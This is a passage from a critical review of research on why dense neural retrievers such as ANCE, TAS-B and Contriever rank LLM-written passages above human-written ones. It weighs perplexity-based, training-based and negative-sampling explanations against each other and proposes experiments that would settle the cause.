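Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, report a typical result for Contriever after training on MS MARCO. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the top result was a relevant human-written passage for 24% of queries and a relevant machine-written one for 31%, a seemingly large relative difference of −25.5. But SciFact has only 300 test queries, so the counts are about 72 and 93. If each of those 165 queries were equally likely to favor either kind of passage, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in ten. Their other dataset, NQ320K, has 7,830 test queries, so its results are much less likely to be due to chance.

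### The perplexity explanation

Dai and colleagues first suggested that machine-written text has more focused meaning and less noise, which makes it easier to match. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, propose a more specific cause. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

n is the number of words and p_i is the probability the model gives word i in its context. If every word has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. Wang and colleagues argue that retrievers reward low perplexity itself.

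They first had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. At lower temperatures, the rewritten passages had lower perplexity and ANCE gave them higher scores. The correlation was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. For each dataset and temperature, human judges compared 20 originals with their rewrites and found the two equally relevant in at least 95% of cases.

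The experiment compared machine-written texts with one another, so it is good evidence that something other than the source matters. But the correlation is between averages for each temperature, so it doesn't measure how well perplexity predicts the score of an individual passage. Temperature can also change other properties of the text, such as how common its words are.

To estimate the effect of perplexity, Wang and colleagues drew a causal graph. In it, a passage's meaning affects both its perplexity and its true relevance, and both of these affect the retriever's score. The source (human or machine) affects perplexity only. Since meaning influences the score by two routes, a simple regression of score on perplexity would mix them up. They therefore used a two-stage regression:

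$$P = \beta_1 S + \tilde{P}, \qquad \hat{R} = \beta_2\,(\hat\beta_1 S) + \tilde{R}$$

S is 1 for a machine-written passage and 0 for a human-written one, P is perplexity, and R̂ is the retriever's score. P̃ and R̃ are what the regressions leave unexplained. The first stage estimates how much rewriting changes perplexity, and the second relates only that change to the score. For ANCE on the 2019 Deep Learning queries, both coefficients were −0.44 in one run, so rewriting lowered perplexity by 0.44, and that drop raised the score by about 0.19 (−0.44 × −0.44).

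The table shows the estimates of β₂, with p-values in brackets. BERT and RoBERTa here are dense retrievers built on those models.

| Retriever | Deep Learning 2019 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32 (0.0001) | −1.69 (0.02) | −2.44 (0.06) |
| RoBERTa | −28.15 (<0.001) | +2.42 (0.08) | −6.42 (0.002) |
| ANCE | −0.52 (0.009) | +0.09 (0.21) | −0.23 (0.15) |
| TAS-B | −0.96 (0.01) | −0.48 (0.006) | −0.39 (0.10) |
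| Contriever | −0.02 (0.33) | −0.05 (<0.001) | −0.02 (0.24) |
| coCondenser | −0.69 (0.03) | −0.32 (0.008) | −0.26 (0.41) |

Ten of the 18 effects are significant at the 5% level, and all ten are negative. (The sizes aren't comparable between retrievers, whose scores have different scales.)

However, the regression can't show that perplexity is the cause, because it assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. Rewriting also changes length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The second stage uses S multiplied by a constant, so its p-value only tests whether machine-written passages score differently on average. Replacing perplexity with passage length would give the same p-values and make length appear to be the cause.

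In the TREC-COVID column, the positive coefficients for RoBERTa and ANCE mean that machine-written passages scored slightly lower on average. Yet in the top three results, both retrievers clearly favoured machine-written text, with relative differences of −48.1 and −33.6. The two results may differ because the regression averages over all relevant passages, of which TREC-COVID has hundreds per query, while the ranking measure depends only on the highest scores.

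Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the effect. Under certain conditions, the gradients of the training losses for predicting hidden words and for retrieval are positively related, so changes that make a text more predictable also raise its relevance score. The proof requires a retriever that averages its token vectors, so it doesn't cover TAS-B, which scores documents from the CLS token but shows the same preference.

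Finally, they corrected the retrievers' scores by subtracting β₂P. On the 2019 Deep Learning queries, this changed TAS-B's relative difference from −49.2 to −10.0, but it changed ANCE's from −21.0 to +35.0, a strong preference for human-written text. The correction may be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because correcting for any other property that differs between the sources could also reduce the bias.

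### Following retrievers through training

ANCE and TAS-B are hard to study before relevance training because their developers started with a general language model and trained it directly on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl chose retrievers that already work after training on unlabelled text: Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever. They measured source bias before and after different kinds of further training. Each cell in the table gives the relative difference for the top result, first on SciFact and then on NQ320K.

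| Retriever | Before further training | Trained on MS MARCO | Trained on the dataset's human-written passages | Trained on their machine-written twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +20 / +18 | −26 / −23 | −17 / +96 | −57 / −50 |
| E5 | −117 / +51 | −38 / −17 | −10 / +44 | −17 / −6 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ | −11 / −96 | −76 / +7 | +17 / +46 | −25 / +16 |
| AugTriever, All | +8 / −91 | −71 / −5 | −10 / +33 | −55 / −4 |

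Before further training, the retrievers had no common preference, and Contriever favoured human-written text on both datasets. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight values were negative.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text, but in three of the eight cases the shift went the other way. Their training runs also seem to have damaged some retrievers. The second AugTriever placed a relevant human-written passage first for 24.7% of SciFact queries before MS MARCO training and for only 3.0% afterwards. Its value of −71 therefore compares about 9 queries with 19. Contriever's results are more reliable because Xion and Nejdl used a public version that someone else had already trained on MS MARCO.

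The last two columns are better evidence that training matters, because the queries and the meaning of the passages were the same and only the wording differed. In all eight cases, training on the machine-written twins moved the preference towards machine-written text. But the retrievers trained on passages from the same collection they later searched, so they may have learned to favour those particular passages rather than a style. Testing them on a collection they were not trained on would distinguish between these explanations.

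### A retriever's own perplexity

Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation. They objected that BERT's perplexity is the same for every retriever, so it can't explain why preferences change with training. They therefore measured perplexity by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever's own network.

For each query, they compared the relevant human-written passage with its machine-written counterpart. The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the passage with the lower perplexity also gets the higher relevance score. It would be 50% by chance and well above that if retrievers gave higher scores to text that is more predictable to them.

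On SciFact, Contriever's rate was 42.2% before relevance training and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl report that the rates for both Contriever and E5 stayed close to 50% or below it at every training stage on both datasets. They conclude that perplexity doesn't explain source bias.

With about 300 pairs, the margin of error is nearly six points either way, so 46.1% is compatible with chance, while 42.2% is probably below it. Neither value supports the idea that Contriever scores text higher when it can predict that text more easily.

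The measure is the weak point, because BERT's prediction layer was trained on BERT's internal vectors, and further training changes those vectors. If the layer no longer works properly on them, the perplexities will be partly noise and the agreement rate will be close to 50% whatever the retriever rewards. Wang and colleagues had used the same construction to compare retrievers, and found that those with lower perplexity generally ranked better, except for Contriever. The two precise values in Xion and Nejdl's text are for Contriever, the retriever on which the measure is most doubtful. They could check the measure by reporting how often the retriever's own perplexity is lower for the machine-written twin, and how often it agrees with BERT's.

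### Thirteen retrievers and the choice of negative examples

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 retrievers on 14 Cocktail datasets. Their measure doesn't use relevance labels. It adds up the weights of the human-written passages in the top five, subtracts those of the machine-written ones, and divides by the total weight:

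$$\Delta\mathrm{NDSR@5} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} c_i w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

c_i is +1 if the passage at rank i is human-written and −1 if it is machine-written. The value would be −0.28 if a retriever always placed the machine-written twin directly above the original. If twins were always adjacent in the ranking, a value of −0.1 would mean the machine-written one came first about two times in three.

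The table shows each retriever's average over the 14 datasets. For the three retrievers that learned from unlabelled text, it also shows the average after Huang and colleagues trained them on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | Type | Average | Datasets favouring machine-written text | Average after MS MARCO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B | relevance-trained | −0.115 | 14 | |
| ANCE | relevance-trained | −0.106 | 14 | |
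| coCondenser | relevance-trained | −0.104 | 14 | |
| RetroMAE | relevance-trained | −0.099 | 14 | |
| DRAGON | relevance-trained | −0.099 | 14 | |
| GTE | general-purpose | −0.072 | 13 | |
| BGE | general-purpose | −0.013 | 7 | |
| E5 | general-purpose | +0.007 | 4 | |
| M3E | general-purpose | +0.061 | 3 | |
| BCE | general-purpose | +0.204 | 2 | |
| E5, unsupervised | unlabelled text | −0.020 | 8 | −0.107 |
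| Contriever | unlabelled text | +0.019 | 7 | −0.066 |
| SimCSE | unlabelled text | +0.167 | 1 | −0.089 |

All 70 values for the relevance-trained retrievers are negative, and 61 are statistically significant. Training on MS MARCO also gave the other three retrievers a preference for machine-written text on nearly every dataset. These runs are more convincing than those by Xion and Nejdl because the retrievers still ranked well after training.

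Relevance training doesn't always create the preference, though. The full E5 model had no overall preference in this comparison, although Xion and Nejdl report that its training data included MS MARCO. In their own tests, Xion and Nejdl measured a clear preference for machine-written text in E5 (−22.7 on SciFact and −29.4 on NQ320K). The two groups may have used different versions of the model.

Length explains part of the preference but not all of it. In 11 of the 12 text collections behind the datasets, the machine-written passages were shorter than the originals, by up to 19%. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the originals, the average for the five relevance-trained retrievers shrank from −0.105 to −0.047. Most individual values stayed negative, even though length now favoured the human-written passages if anything. (A different language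 model wrote the longer versions, so length wasn't the only change.)

Huang and colleagues think the preference comes from how training data pair relevant passages with irrelevant ones. In MS MARCO, passages that annotators marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by 0.21 standard deviations. Machine-written passages also have lower perplexity than human-written ones, by 0.27 standard deviations. A retriever that learns to recognise the style of marked passages would therefore also favour machine-written ones.

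They tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different sources of negative examples.

| Negative examples | Average ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked relevant to other queries in the same training batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Those passages plus a similar passage from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only the similar passage from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |
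| A similar passage, chosen by BM25 from those marked relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

This is the best experiment in the dispute because only the negative examples changed, while the starting model, queries and relevant passages stayed the same. When both the positive and negative examples were passages that annotators had marked as relevant to some query, the preference nearly disappeared. The last row shows that difficult negatives alone don't cause the preference. The experiment doesn't identify which property the retriever learned, because marked passages may differ from the others in many ways besides perplexity.

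Training on Natural Questions gave conflicting results. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on that dataset, and it favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. All four retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on the human-written passages of NQ320K, which comes from the same source, favoured human-written text. Different negative examples could explain why only one group found a preference for machine-written text, but they don't explain why the other found a strong preference for human-written text. That result fits better with the retrievers having learned the particular passages.

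### What would settle the cause

The three later studies agree that ANCE, TAS-B and the MS MARCO version of Contriever tend to favour machine-written text, but they disagree about why. Wang and colleagues consider source bias inherent in retrievers built on pre-trained language models, while the other two groups attribute it to relevance training. SimCSE is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view, because it is built on BERT but favoured human-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets before relevance training.

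Both explanations could still be partly right, since relevance training may have taught the retriever to reward low perplexity. Huang and colleagues found only a tiny correlation between perplexity and relevance scores (−0.021 to −0.033 over 57.6 million query-document pairs). But those documents differ greatly in topic, which could hide an effect of perplexity on whether the retriever ranks the human-written or machine-written version of the same text higher.

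The groups also measured perplexity differently. Wang and colleagues used BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Huang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, which predicts each word from the preceding ones. Both measures are lower for machine-written text, and a third model, Qwen3 8B, gave the same result on all 12 collections, so the choice between BERT and Llama probably doesn't matter much. The retriever's own perplexity might rank the twins quite differently, which could explain why Xion and Nejdl found no agreement. Computing the BERT, Llama and retriever perplexities for the same pairs would test this.

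The existing datasets must contain some pairs in which the human-written passage has the lower perplexity, and a first test of the cause could use these. If low perplexity causes the preference, retrievers should rank the human-written passage higher in those pairs. If they still rank the machine-written one higher, something else must be causing the preference. These pairs may be unusual in other ways, so a stronger test would create human-written and machine-written versions of each passage at both low and high perplexity, all of equal length.

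Researchers could also test where the preference comes from by scoring these versions with two copies of the same starting model. They would train both on MS MARCO with the same queries and relevant passages, but only one copy's negative examples would match the relevant passages in perplexity. If only the copy with unmatched negatives favours low-perplexity text, it learned to do so in training. If both copies favour it equally, the preference more likely comes from pre-training. If both favour machine-written text even when perplexity is equal, perplexity isn't the main cause.
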